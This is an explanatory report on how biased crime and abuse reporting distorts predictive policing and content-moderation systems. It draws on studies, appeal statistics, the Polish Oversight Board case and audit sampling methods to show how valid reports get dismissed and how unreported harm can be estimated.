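*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated six years of crime in Bogotá to examine the effects of unequal reporting. The rates of victimisation and reporting in 19 districts came from a survey of about 10,000 residents. Between 13% and 33% of victims had gone to the police, depending on the district. Each day, a model similar to PredPol's picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the most predicted crime.

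The model predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district when it trained on every simulated crime. When it trained only on reported crimes, it predicted 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, which had the city's highest victimisation rate and lowest reporting rate, and 126.1% in Kennedy. On average, a cell in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would select it as a hot spot.

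Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate brought the hot-spot counts closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong cells within a district. This is because the adjustment raises the prediction for every cell in a district by the same factor, though some cells have lost more reports than others. Similarly, a moderation team that adjusted for B's overall reporting rate would raise its estimates of crude insults and veiled threats by the same factor, even if one had lost more reports than the other.

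Akpinar and colleagues did not let patrols affect later data, so their result is strong evidence that unequal reporting distorts a model in a single round, but it does not show whether the distortion grows over later rounds.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) reused the Bogotá set-up but restored the feedback by making crimes near predicted hot spots more likely to enter the records. Discovery rates were 80–100% in hot spots and 20–50% elsewhere. It measured unfairness between districts by comparing how many hot spots the model predicted in each, relative to the true number. Across 105 configurations, average unfairness rose from 0.739% to 21.522%.

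Raising the discovery rate outside the hot spots made the outcome fairer, while raising it inside them made the outcome slightly less fair. The rate outside explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, compared with about 5% for the rate inside. If moderation works similarly, a platform would gain more from reviewing additional low-ranked reports than from reviewing the top of the queue more thoroughly.

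That lesson may not apply to every system. In the same study's simulation of opioid risk scores, the choice of prediction model explained 97% of the variation. In its simulation of bank loans, the lending policy explained 77%.

The direction of a feedback loop's bias can also vary. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, with 20 runs for each of eight settings. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average than ordinary hot-spot policing, but its bias grew faster. In some settings the patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier simulations of Oakland. The study used either no crime reports or the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, so it provides little evidence about unequal reporting.

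Some feedback loops correct their own errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommendation system that started with wrong assumptions about one group's interests. Each interaction added accurate information, and after 50,000 steps the error had almost disappeared. In another of its simulations, retraining made the data representative of one group after very few steps but took much longer for the other. Simply collecting more data works best in cases like these, because the new data is accurate. A wrongly dismissed report instead adds a false label to the training data.

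### Observed behaviour

Evidence from real institutions covers only parts of these loops. In a randomised trial reported in 2018 and recounted by Semsar and colleagues, Brantingham, Mohler and colleagues compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. They found no significant racial differences in arrests between the two, which is some reassurance about the immediate effect. The trial didn't examine what happens after long use, when the algorithm's own patrols have shaped its data.

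The closest evidence on discouraged reporting comes from complaints against the police. Ba and colleagues propose a loop in which people who see oversight failing become less willing to report misconduct, which weakens oversight further. Between 2015 and 2020, investigators upheld about 10% of allegations in New York, 12% in Chicago and 14% in Philadelphia. The researchers showed residents statistics like these and asked them the same questions before and after.

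On a four-point scale, trust in the police fell by 0.13 in New York and 0.16 in Philadelphia. The fall of 0.05 in Chicago was just short of statistical significance. Willingness to call the police as a crime victim fell by 0.08 in Philadelphia and 0.04 in a national sample, with no clear change in New York or Chicago. These effects are small, and calling the police about a crime is not the same as complaining about an officer. The August 2023 draft does not report how the statistics affect willingness to file a complaint, the link on which the theory most depends.

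The survey did test the effect of delay, by randomly varying how long people were told an investigation would take. Compared with a wait of six to twelve months, a wait of more than a year reduced willingness to file by 0.25 points in Chicago and 0.15 in Philadelphia, on a five-point scale. A wait of under six months increased it by 0.28 in New York and 0.19 in Philadelphia. The complaints were hypothetical, but because the waits were assigned at random, the results suggest that slow investigations deter some people from filing at all.

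*Going the Extra Mile* (2025) examined actual complaints after Chicago suddenly moved its complaint centre, which forced some residents to travel further. It compared changes in complaints between residents whose travel burden rose by different amounts. A greater burden deterred complaints, most of all from people who had been seeking help from the police. It is reasonable to guess that having a complaint dismissed also deters people from complaining again, but this study did not test that.

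Complaining can also affect other people in the complainant's group. *Complaints about police misconduct have adverse effects for Black civilians* (Kraft and Newman, 2023) compares monthly complaints and street stops in New York from 2003 to 2014. Its model predicts that after a jump of 330 complaints from Black civilians, stops of Black civilians rise from about 18,000 to 20,000 the next month. After a jump of 100 complaints from White civilians, it predicts that stops of White civilians fall from about 3,500 to 3,000 over four months. The study found no clear pattern for Latino civilians.

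Retaliation would explain this, and several details fit. The increase followed only complaints against White officers, depended on officers knowing about the complaint, and appeared only in stops that left officers more discretion. But the data are observational, and Kraft and Newman do not claim to prove causation. The study also counts all complaints, not only those that failed. In an initial check, changes in stops did not predict later changes in complaints, so these data show no sign that the extra stops deterred people from complaining.

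The evidence from platforms comes from a handful of interviews. In *Enabling Developers, Protecting Users* (2024), a man who reported harassment in a virtual-reality game and never heard back said he had "no idea whether it's actually doing anything", which discouraged him from reporting. People interviewed for *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023) described flagging posts and seeing neither a notification nor any action. Some then confronted the poster themselves.

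Teenagers in *Available but Not Usable* (2026) were sometimes unsure whether a report had worked, because the content stayed on their screen. They were mostly reporting harmless content from research accounts, so the study covers only what the screen showed after a report. None of these studies tracked whether people reported less afterwards. A platform could check this in its own logs by comparing how often people report again after an upheld report and after a dismissed one.

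### Moderation systems that learn from their own decisions

No one appears to have published measurements of any of the three loops across training rounds, either in a live moderation system or in the safety training of an AI model. Developers are nevertheless building the connections for these loops. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, recommends that future versions include moderators' feedback and decisions, and data from user appeals.

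A company that builds such a system may have trouble detecting a feedback loop from its own figures, because its test set can inherit the same bias, as the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimated how large a gap biased records can hide. Four tools for predicting reoffending gave Black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than those of White people with similar arrest records. When the researchers instead matched people on an estimate of the crimes they had committed, including those that led to no arrest, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points. The second estimate relies on partly synthetic records, but the first depends on the assumption that arrests reflect everyone's offending equally well.

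A survey avoids this circularity because its answers don't depend on anyone having filed a report. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes a survey in which Meta asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had met bullying, impersonation and other problems in the past seven days. If members of B kept describing the same amount of abuse in such a survey while filing fewer reports, the decline would more likely be due to discouragement than to safer conversations.

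*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a live system that has a feedback loop and some protection against it. The system judges each new post by retrieving similar past cases, each of which counts as a vote. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases, and the system now collects more from its own moderation logs. A wrong label among the stored cases could therefore influence the verdict on every similar post.

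To limit this, moderators check samples of the logged cases against the current policy at irregular intervals. When the policy changes, they search for the affected cases and correct the labels and recorded reasons. These checks can remove errors caused by haste or an outdated rule. They are less likely to help with the front-door message unless the moderators also see the history behind it.

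## Measuring how often valid reports are dismissed, and whose

In the running example, reviewers uphold 90% of the valid reports they read from group A and 60% of those from group B. A real platform wouldn't know either figure, because it knows how many reports it dismissed but not how many of those were valid. To find out, it needs someone to judge the dismissed reports again. Appeals provide a second judgment, but only for a small and unusual selection of cases. An audit can cover all the dismissed reports, but only the platform has the records to run one.

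### What appeals show

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users take disputes with a platform to an independent body, including disputes over reported content that the platform left up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives results for such cases on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. The Centre reviewed over 2,100 items that platforms had left up and overturned the decision in 63% of cases. It checks whether each decision was consistent with the platform's own rules, so an overturned decision is close to a wrongly dismissed report.

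| Rule at issue | Cases reviewed | Decisions overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Violence and crime | 183 | 138 | 75% |
| Hate speech | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |
| Harassment and bullying | 79 | 29 | 37% |
| Misinformation | 310 | 96 | 31% |

The Centre overturns 70% of the hate-speech dismissals it reviews, but the error rate among all dismissals may be very different. The Centre sees only the cases that people choose to bring, and people are more likely to bring a case they expect to win. Suppose a platform dismisses 100,000 reports, of which 5,000 were valid. If a fifth of the people with valid reports dispute the dismissal, and 0.45% of the others do, the Centre receives 1,000 valid cases and about 430 invalid ones. It then overturns 70% of the decisions it reviews, although only 5% of all the dismissals were wrong. Other assumptions about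 who complains would give the same 70% with a much higher error rate, so the figure doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the error rate.

The Centre's own account shows this selection. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases, nearly half the total. They were partly building datasets to show that platforms repeatedly miss certain kinds of hate speech, so they had reason to choose clear examples. The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions disputed by the Slovak group digiQ and 64% of those disputed by the Polish group Never Again. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist posts about one football match, many comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre had overturned all 20 of the decisions it had reviewed so far in those cases.

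The low rate for harassment is also hard to interpret. Platforms may handle those reports better, or the Centre may lack the same context the platforms' reviewers lacked, as it would with the front-door message.

When a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content, the Centre may decide in the user's favour without judging the content. The Centre leaves these default decisions out of its published overturn rates, and anyone using its outcomes as labels should exclude them too. About 1,100 disputes over content left up ended in default, and counting them as errors would raise the overturn rate from 63% to about 75%. Across all types of dispute, 7,378 of 10,285 decisions were defaults, mostly about suspended accounts, and including them would raise the rate from 59% to 88%.

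Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), which covers October 2025 to September 2026, reports an overturn rate of 74% for all reviewed disputes, higher than the Centre's earlier figures. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the number of reviewed decisions at nearly 5,000. Part of the rise comes from scams. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 reported scam items that platforms had left up, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. Without those cases the rate would still be about 71%. Platforms may have become worse at applying their rules, or users better at choosing cases, but we can't separate these explanations using the totals alone.

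Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that all eleven of the EU's dispute bodies are free for users and that the platform pays the fee regardless of who wins. They argue that the fees now reward quantity rather than quality, and they call for empirical study. A body paid per case has some incentive to keep users coming back, but that isn't evidence that it decides cases wrongly.

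Even a correct ruling may not change the training data. Of more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaign groups' cases, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In the rest, the platform had rejected the ruling or not replied, and presumably still has the content recorded as "harmless".

Larger totals are less informative. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own appeals systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. The Commission describes these as decisions affecting users' content or accounts, and doesn't separate appeals by users who were moderated from appeals by users who reported others. If most came from moderated users, the 30% mainly measures wrongful removals.

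Tumblr counts appeals by reporters separately from appeals by authors. According to its owner, Automattic, it received 153 reporter appeals in the second half of 2025. Automattic classed 144 of them (94%) as invalid, meaning that they didn't contest an earlier decision. Some of these messages reported something new. Tumblr approved one of the other nine. In the same period it approved 3,488 author appeals, 42% of those it received. A classifier trained on these outcomes would get 3,488 corrections towards "harmless" and one towards "harmful".

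Outsiders also can't work out a dismissal rate from the EU's public records. Platforms must file a statement in a central database each time they act against content or an account, so a report dismissed without action leaves no entry. The number of successful reports is uncertain too. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports for the second half of 2025. The database had 1,755,538 Snapchat actions that followed ordinary users' notices of illegal content, but Snapchat's report gave 2,961. For YouTube, the figures were 210,933 in the database and 418,761 in its report.

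The same reports give the recall of each platform's automated moderation, or the share of violating items it catches. Facebook put its recall at 52%, TikTok at 94% and YouTube, for user content, at 0.15%. These gaps probably reflect differences in how the platforms measure recall as much as differences in performance.

Outsiders can instead flag harmful posts and check whether platforms remove them. The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging* reports that platforms removed about 19% of antisemitic content that someone had formally flagged and about 18% of antisemitic content that nobody had flagged. If the two sets of posts were similar, flagging made almost no difference. But a post can be antisemitic without breaking a platform's rules, so the share of flagged content that stayed up, about 81%, is not a rate of wrongful dismissal.

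### Twelve reports about one post

A single case documented from start to finish shows what the totals leave out. In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag. The text, in Polish, called them a new technology, "Curtains that hang themselves", and added "spring cleaning" with a heart. The user's profile said "I am a transphobe." *Post in Polish targeting trans people*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews selected content decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, traces what happened next.

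Eleven people reported the post 12 times. Meta's software closed ten of the reports without human review. It closed the first hate-speech report because the post scored low for severity and for virality, a measure of how many people had seen it. It then closed later hate-speech reports as duplicates, a practice Meta says keeps decisions on the same post consistent. The other two reports, both made under the rule on suicide and self-injury, went to human reviewers, who both found no violation. Neither reviewer acted under the hate-speech rule, though Meta said they could have.

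Three people then appealed. A reviewer upheld the original decision in one appeal, again under the suicide rule, and software closed the two hate-speech appeals. By then, software had closed 12 of the 15 complaints about the post and human reviewers had rejected the other three. No one had reviewed a complaint filed under the hate-speech rule.

One of the people who had reported the post appealed to the Board. After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again, decided it broke both rules, and removed it. Meta also disabled the account, which already had several violations. The Board overturned the original decision and said the main problem was enforcement, since the post had broken the rules as written.

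Meta said, however, that its reviewers' decisions matched "a strict application of our internal guidelines", under which an attack on a flag normally counts as an attack on an idea, not on people. It changed its mind because an idea cannot hang itself, so the attack had to be on people. The reviewers may therefore have followed their instructions and still dismissed a valid report. An audit that checked decisions only against the internal guidelines could have passed all three decisions.

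The Board accepted that merging duplicate reports is reasonable at this scale, but said that doing so makes the first decision matter more. In this case the first "decision" on hate speech was a priority score. The Board also said that the number of complaints was a warning, given how few people had seen the post, and that Meta's appeal reviewers often seem to have no more expertise than the first reviewers.

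This one case doesn't show how common such failures are, partly because the Board chose it to help examine how accurately Meta enforces its hate-speech rule. But it does show that repeated dismissals aren't necessarily independent evidence. If an engineer saw that 12 reports and three appeals had all failed, the label "harmless" would seem unusually reliable.

### Whose complaints succeed

No platform appears to publish how often it upholds complaints from each group of users, or complaints about attacks on each group. The nearest figures come from complaints against the police. *Complaining While Black* (Faber and Kalbfeld, 2019) examined allegations against Chicago officers between 2011 and 2014. Among 10,077 complaints, 2% of those from Black residents led to a recommended sanction, compared with 7% of those from Latino residents and 20% of those from white residents, according to Social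 Work Today's *Only 2% of Black Chicagoans’ Allegations of Police Misconduct Were Sustained*.

Other research on Chicago points in the same direction as this tenfold gap. A 2017 study by Headley and colleagues, summarised by Georgetown's Evidence for Justice in *Racial Disparities in Police Misconduct Allegations in Chicago*, found that Black complainants were three to five times more likely to receive an unfavourable outcome. However, Faber and Kalbfeld wrote that they could not prove explicit racial discrimination. Investigators might have treated similar complaints differently, or the complaints might have differed in what they alleged and how much evidence supported them.

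An invented example shows why uphold rates cannot settle this. Suppose that reviewers never uphold an invalid report.

| | Reports | Valid reports | Share of valid reports upheld | Reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Group B, if it files more invalid reports | 100 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Group B, if there is dismissal bias | 100 | 80 | 45% | 36 |

Either way, the platform records 72 upheld reports for A and 36 for B. Equal uphold rates can also hide unequal dismissal of valid reports. If discouragement had left only B's most certain reporters, all 100 of B's reports might be valid. If reviewers then upheld 72 of them, the same number as for A, they would be dismissing 28% of B's valid reports, compared with 10% of A's.

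Whether a complaint succeeds can also vary with where the incident took place and the officer's race. Faber and Kalbfeld found that white residents' complaints were more likely to succeed when the incident took place in a high-crime or predominantly Black neighbourhood, and that complaints against white officers were less likely to succeed. *How Neighborhood Inequalities Shape Police Misconduct Redress* (2026), a conference abstract with preliminary results from over 20,000 complaints, found that complaints about incidents in majority-white police beats succeeded more often, whatever the complainant's race. Complaints from poorer beats succeeded less often.

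On a platform, the counterpart of a neighbourhood might be a language, a country or a review queue. If reviewers who read Slovak have less time per report, they will wrongly dismiss more reports of hate speech in Slovak, including those from people outside the groups under attack. For a Roma user the result is the same as if the reviewers were prejudiced, but the remedy is different, so it is worth comparing groups within the same language and queue as well as overall.

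A platform can hold the content fixed with a paired test. It takes a set of abusive messages, swaps the group each one names, and puts both versions into the ordinary review queue on different days. If reviewers dismiss one version more often, differences in validity probably don't explain it. The test works for crude abuse that keeps its meaning after the swap, but it wouldn't work for the Polish post, where the insult depended on a particular flag and a particular group's suicide rate.

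### Who does the judging

The best evidence that a reviewer's background affects the label comes from paid raters of online comments, not from moderators applying a platform's rules. In *Like Trainer, Like Bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) trained some classifiers on comments labelled by men and others on comments labelled by women, then compared their performance. The study was exploratory and looked only at gender.

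Later studies are larger and cover more groups. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2021) surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal et al., 2022) compared how African American raters, LGBTQ raters and raters from neither group labeled the same 25,500 comments. Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labeled comments about those identities.

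Raters' beliefs also affect their judgments. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A panel of such raters would tend to dismiss valid reports of abuse against Black users and uphold invalid reports about what Black users write.

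Demographics are still a poor guide to any one person. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict how individual raters would label text. Including raters' demographic details improved the predictions, but mostly because the details helped identify individual raters, and the models learned little about groups. It would be a mistake to treat one gay reviewer's vote on a panel as the view of gay users. Raters in these studies also judged whether a comment was toxic, which leaves more room for opinion than judging whether it breaks a written rule, so the differences among trained moderators may be smaller.

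For coded attacks, however, the reviewer's main task is to recognise the meaning. Suppose people from the affected group recognise a kind of coded attack 80% of the time, other reviewers recognise it 30% of the time, and they all judge independently. A panel of three reviewers from outside the group that decides by majority catches 22% of these attacks. Replacing one of them with a member of the group raises that to only 43%, because the other two can still outvote the person who understood the message. With two members of the group, the panel catches 74%.

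If one vote for "harmful" is enough to trigger a discussion, the panel with a single member of the group will at least discuss 90% of the attacks. It will also discuss more harmless messages, which takes more time but doesn't by itself create a false label. Whatever rule the platform uses, it should store each person's judgment and reason, because recording a two-to-one vote only as "harmless" hides the information an auditor most needs.

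### Auditing dismissed reports

An audit starts with a list of everything the platform closed without action over a period such as three months. Auditors draw one random sample from the items a reviewer dismissed and another from the items software closed. Leaving out the automatic closures would hide most of what happened to the Polish post. The list should include each post only once, because otherwise a post with 12 reports would be 12 times as likely to be sampled as a post with one.

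The error rate from each sample should then be weighted by the size of the group it came from. Suppose software closed 90,000 items, 12% of them wrongly, and reviewers dismissed 10,000, 4% of them wrongly. Pooling two samples of equal size would give a rate of 8%, but the true rate is 11.2% because software closed most of the items.

The number of items to draw depends on the error rate p and on how precise the answer has to be. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points, the usual formula is

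n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / 0.03²

This gives 385 items if the error rate is 10%, 683 if it is 20%, and 1,068 in the worst case, 50%. Nobody knows the error rate beforehand, so it is safer to plan for 20% or to judge a hundred items first to estimate it. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many items.

These figures apply separately to each pile within each group. An audit of five groups that samples automatic closures and reviewers' dismissals separately needs ten samples of 683 items, or 6,830 items in total. If three people each spend three minutes on every item, the audit takes about 1,000 hours. If a small group has fewer than 683 closed items in a pile, the auditors can judge them all.

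Comparing two groups takes a larger sample than measuring one. If both groups have an error rate near 10% and a sample of 385, the interval around the difference between them is about 4.2 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the true rates are 10% and 15%, the audit needs about 680 items from each group.

The choice of rate matters even more than the sample size. The sample directly measures the share of dismissed reports that were valid, but this rate depends heavily on how many invalid reports were also dismissed. The next table scales up the running example a hundredfold and adds 30,000 reports about harmless messages for each group, all correctly dismissed.

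| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports that reviewers read | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| Valid reports upheld | 28,800 | 6,000 |
| Valid reports dismissed | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Invalid reports dismissed | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of dismissed reports that were valid | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Share of valid reports that were dismissed | 10% | 40% |

The share of dismissed reports that were valid is almost the same for both groups, and an audit with a 3-point margin couldn't tell them apart. The share of valid reports that were dismissed, which defines dismissal bias, is four times as high for B. Auditors can calculate this second share by multiplying the first by the number of dismissed reports and comparing the result with the number of valid reports upheld. With a 3-point margin on the first share, the second is about 7–13% for A and 33–46% for B, so the ranges don't overlap.

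That calculation treats every upheld report as valid, so the auditors should also sample upheld reports to test this. Mixing these with the dismissed reports also makes it harder for the panel to guess the original decisions, which it could do if it knew it was reviewing only dismissed reports.

The second review should be blind, so the panel doesn't see what the first reviewer or the software decided, or how many people complained. The panel needs to see the context, such as earlier messages and the poster's profile, which the earlier reviewers may not have had. In the Polish case, the profile alone contained a violation.

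The panel should apply the rules that were in force when the platform made its decision. In December 2023, Meta moved its ban on violent speech against protected groups from its hate-speech policy to its policy on violence and incitement, so someone auditing the Polish post later could look under the wrong heading and find no violation. It also helps to judge separately whether the item broke the published rules and whether the first reviewer followed the internal guidance. If the item broke the rules but the reviewer followed the guidance in dismissing the report, the guidance needs changing, and retraining the reviewer wouldn't help.

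Panels make mistakes as well, and their mistakes matter most when wrongful dismissals are rare. Suppose a panel recognises 90% of the violations in the dismissed pile but also calls 2% of harmless items harmful. If the true error rate is 10%, the panel reports 10.8%, which is close enough. If it is 1%, the panel reports 2.9%, almost three times too high. When both of the panel's own rates are known, the correction is

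true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of violations the panel recognises and f is the share of harmless items it wrongly calls harmful. A platform can estimate s and f by planting items whose status is already clear. The estimate will be too optimistic for coded threats if all the planted items are crude insults.

To look for dismissal bias, the auditors also need to group the items. Platforms often don't know the ethnicity, religion or sexuality of the people who report. Asking would be intrusive, and inferring these traits from behaviour would be worse. The auditors can instead group items by the target of the harm. The Polish post, for example, was aimed at transgender people, whoever the 11 reporters were. One set of people can record the target of each item and another can judge whether it breaks the rules, so that neither judgment influences the other. An item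 with two targets counts in both groups.

This shows whether the platform dismisses reports of harm to some groups more often, but it fails when the target isn't visible, as in the front-door message. It also cannot show whether reviewers trust some reporters less than others. Measuring that would require reporters to volunteer information about themselves, perhaps in a survey after the case closes.

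For messages like that, the auditors can contact some of the people whose reports were dismissed and ask what the reviewer didn't know. Many won't answer, and those who have given up on the platform are probably the least likely to, so the replies won't be a random sample. But if a tenth of the people who reply describe a history that makes a harmless-looking message a threat, the error rate estimated from the text alone is too low. Even a perfect sample of reports would leave out people who never reported anything.

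## Estimating the harm that nobody reports

In the running example, groups A and B each receive 1,000 abusive messages. A's members report 400 and B's members report 200. A platform that has only the reports can't tell from these totals whether B gets half as much abuse as A or its members are half as likely to report it.

Changes in case numbers over time are just as ambiguous, because a fall can be mistaken for a reduction in harm. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, handled 1,302 cases in 2025 through its service for reporting harmful content, 32% fewer than the year before. The charity attributes the drop to a funding shortage that reduced its capacity, not to any confirmed reduction in harm.

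Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024) point out in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* that when only some true cases are labelled and the rest are mixed in with harmless ones, nobody can work out how common the harm is without a further assumption. The extra information can come from repeat reports, random inspections, surveys or similarities between groups. Most of the research concerns potholes, floods and hospital patients, so these methods are largely untested on platforms and chatbots.

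### Why people stay silent

The reasons people don't report harms affect which harms go unrecorded. *Cleaning Up the Streets* describes interviews with 25 social media users, most of them from marginalised groups. They had to fit each complaint into the platform's categories without knowing how the platform would judge it, and some worried about their privacy. But all 25 had flagged something before, so people who never report may face worse obstacles.

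Victims may also avoid reporting private messages because a report can expose their own side of the conversation. People interviewed for *Is Reporting Worth the Sacrifice of Revealing What I Have Sent?* tended to report abuse in group chats but not in direct messages. Some also saw little to gain from reporting, since banning an account doesn't remove the danger if the abuser has already noted down the victim's home address. The woman who received the front-door message could reasonably have decided not to report it for the same reason.

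*The Impact of Online Abuse* (Storry and Poppleton, 2022) reports a survey of victims in the UK. According to the Victims' Commissioner, who speaks for crime victims, 43% had reported the abuse to internet companies, and 65% of those were dissatisfied with the response. A quarter felt there was no point in reporting. Victims complained that companies told them to block their abusers, who then opened new accounts. The respondents volunteered, so the percentages may not hold for victims in general.

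Reporting forms can discourage people from reporting. A policy brief from RMIT, an Australian university, finds that victims rarely report abuse and that the forms leave no room for their own account. When a message is threatening only because of what happened before it, the victim's account is the evidence of the threat.

Children report even less often. In Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025), a British survey, 71% of children had experienced harm online, and 36% of those had reported it to the platform. Internet Matters warns in *New report reveals 7 in 10 children experience harm online* that low reporting can hide the true scale of harm and reduce pressure on platforms to act. In a survey for Ofcom, summarised in the Lisbon Council's *Children aged 11-17 Response to Exposure to Harmful Content*, 47% of children ignored harmful content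 or scrolled past it. The share who told an adult rose from 10% to 15% after new British safety rules took effect, but platforms have no record of what children tell adults at home.

A child who is being groomed for sexual abuse may not see the danger. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* suggests software on the child's device that could detect language associated with grooming, warn the child and encourage a report. This might help a child who hasn't recognised the abuse, but would probably do less for one who is afraid of the consequences.

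Asking people what they would do is a risky way to estimate reporting rates. In New Zealand, Netsafe (2025) found that three quarters of people thought they were likely to report harmful or dangerous content. That is far above the 36% of British children and 43% of British victims who had done so, though the surveys covered different people and harms.

These reasons also don't reduce all kinds of reports by the same proportion. Fear probably deters more victims when they know the abuser, and privacy concerns probably deter more when a report would reveal intimate photos. Using a single reporting rate for group B would therefore tend to overestimate the number of unreported insults and underestimate the number of unreported threats.

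### Duplicate reports

When a tree falls across a New York pavement, several people may report it to the city. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used these repeat reports to estimate how readily people report problems. The first report establishes that the tree is down, so later reports from other people show how often residents report a problem that is known to exist.

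The method treats reports as independent events that arrive at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If λ is the number of reports a day and the problem stays visible for T days, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − e^(−λT)

An incident visible for 10 days has an 86% chance of being reported at a rate of 0.2 reports a day, and a 39% chance at 0.05 a day. If two neighbourhoods with these rates each had 100 fallen trees visible for 10 days, the city's records would show about 86 in the first and 39 in the second. If the trees stayed down until someone reported them, the average wait for the first report would be 5 days in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second.

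To estimate λ, the analyst starts a clock at each incident's first report and stops it when an inspector arrives, or after a set period such as 100 days. Then

λ = number of later reports ÷ total days on the clock

If a neighbourhood's incidents add up to 300 days of observation and draw 60 later reports, λ is 0.2 reports per day. The first report of each incident doesn't count, because every incident in the records has one by definition, and including it would overstate the reporting rate in neighbourhoods where people rarely report. The choice of when to stop observing also matters, because an analyst who always stopped just before the second report would never count any later reports, even where residents report often.

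Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, adjusting for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the risk. They estimated that the first report of a hazardous tree in poor condition takes 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, it takes 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as those of others. Reporting tended to be faster in places with more white residents, more graduates and higher incomes. In Chicago, with over 900,000 requests, the differences between neighbourhoods were also large, but some of the links with demographics differed from those in New York.

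Tropical Storm Isaias hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests, against about 200 on a normal day. Since most of the damage happened at a known time, the researchers could test their estimated delays against the real ones. When they sorted the incidents into 30 groups by estimated delay, the group averages matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing neighbourhoods, but would be poor at estimating the delay for a single tree.

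The model also had to account for incidents that can never draw a second report, such as a personal request to prune a tree. These were an estimated 66% or so of incidents. A platform would similarly have to account for content that only one person is likely to object to.

### Duplicate reports on platforms

The closest match to a fallen tree on a platform is a public post that many unconnected people see. But posts differ far more in exposure than fallen trees do, so the platform should measure reports per view instead of per day. If viewers report a type of post once per 5,000 views on average, a post with 10,000 views has an 86% chance of at least one report, and a post with 500 views has about a 10% chance. If the platform compared the two posts by days online, the second audience would look more tolerant than it is.

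Differences in who sees a post are harder to adjust for. Suppose 100 hateful posts get 10,000 views each. Half circulate among people who make 2 reports per 10,000 views, and half among sympathisers who make 0.1 reports per 10,000 views. About 43 posts in the first half receive at least one report, and about 5 in the second. The analyst estimates the reporting rate almost entirely from those 43 posts, and so estimates that there are about 57 hateful posts instead of 100. Splitting posts by audience would reduce the error, provided the platform can identify the sympathisers.

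Coordinated campaigns cause the opposite problem, because 50 people who agree to report a post together look like 50 independent witnesses. Repeat reports from one person are easier to handle, and Liu and colleagues removed many of them using anonymised caller details.

A platform can also accidentally destroy the data needed for the estimate. Meta's software, for example, closed several reports about the Polish post as duplicates. Closing duplicates does not harm the estimate if the platform records the time of each report, who made it and how many views the post had by then. If the platform keeps only a single merged case, it looks as though one person objected. If the platform hides a post after the first report, other users can't report it, so the observation period for that post has to end when it is hidden.

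The method doesn't work for private messages. Liu and colleagues say that it suits public problems such as potholes but doesn't easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. The front-door message was visible only to its sender and the woman who received it, so it could never get a report from a second person, whether women in her position report 5% of such messages or 95%. Group chats have several witnesses, but the interviews suggest that people report more readily there, so a rate measured in group chats would be too high for direct messages.

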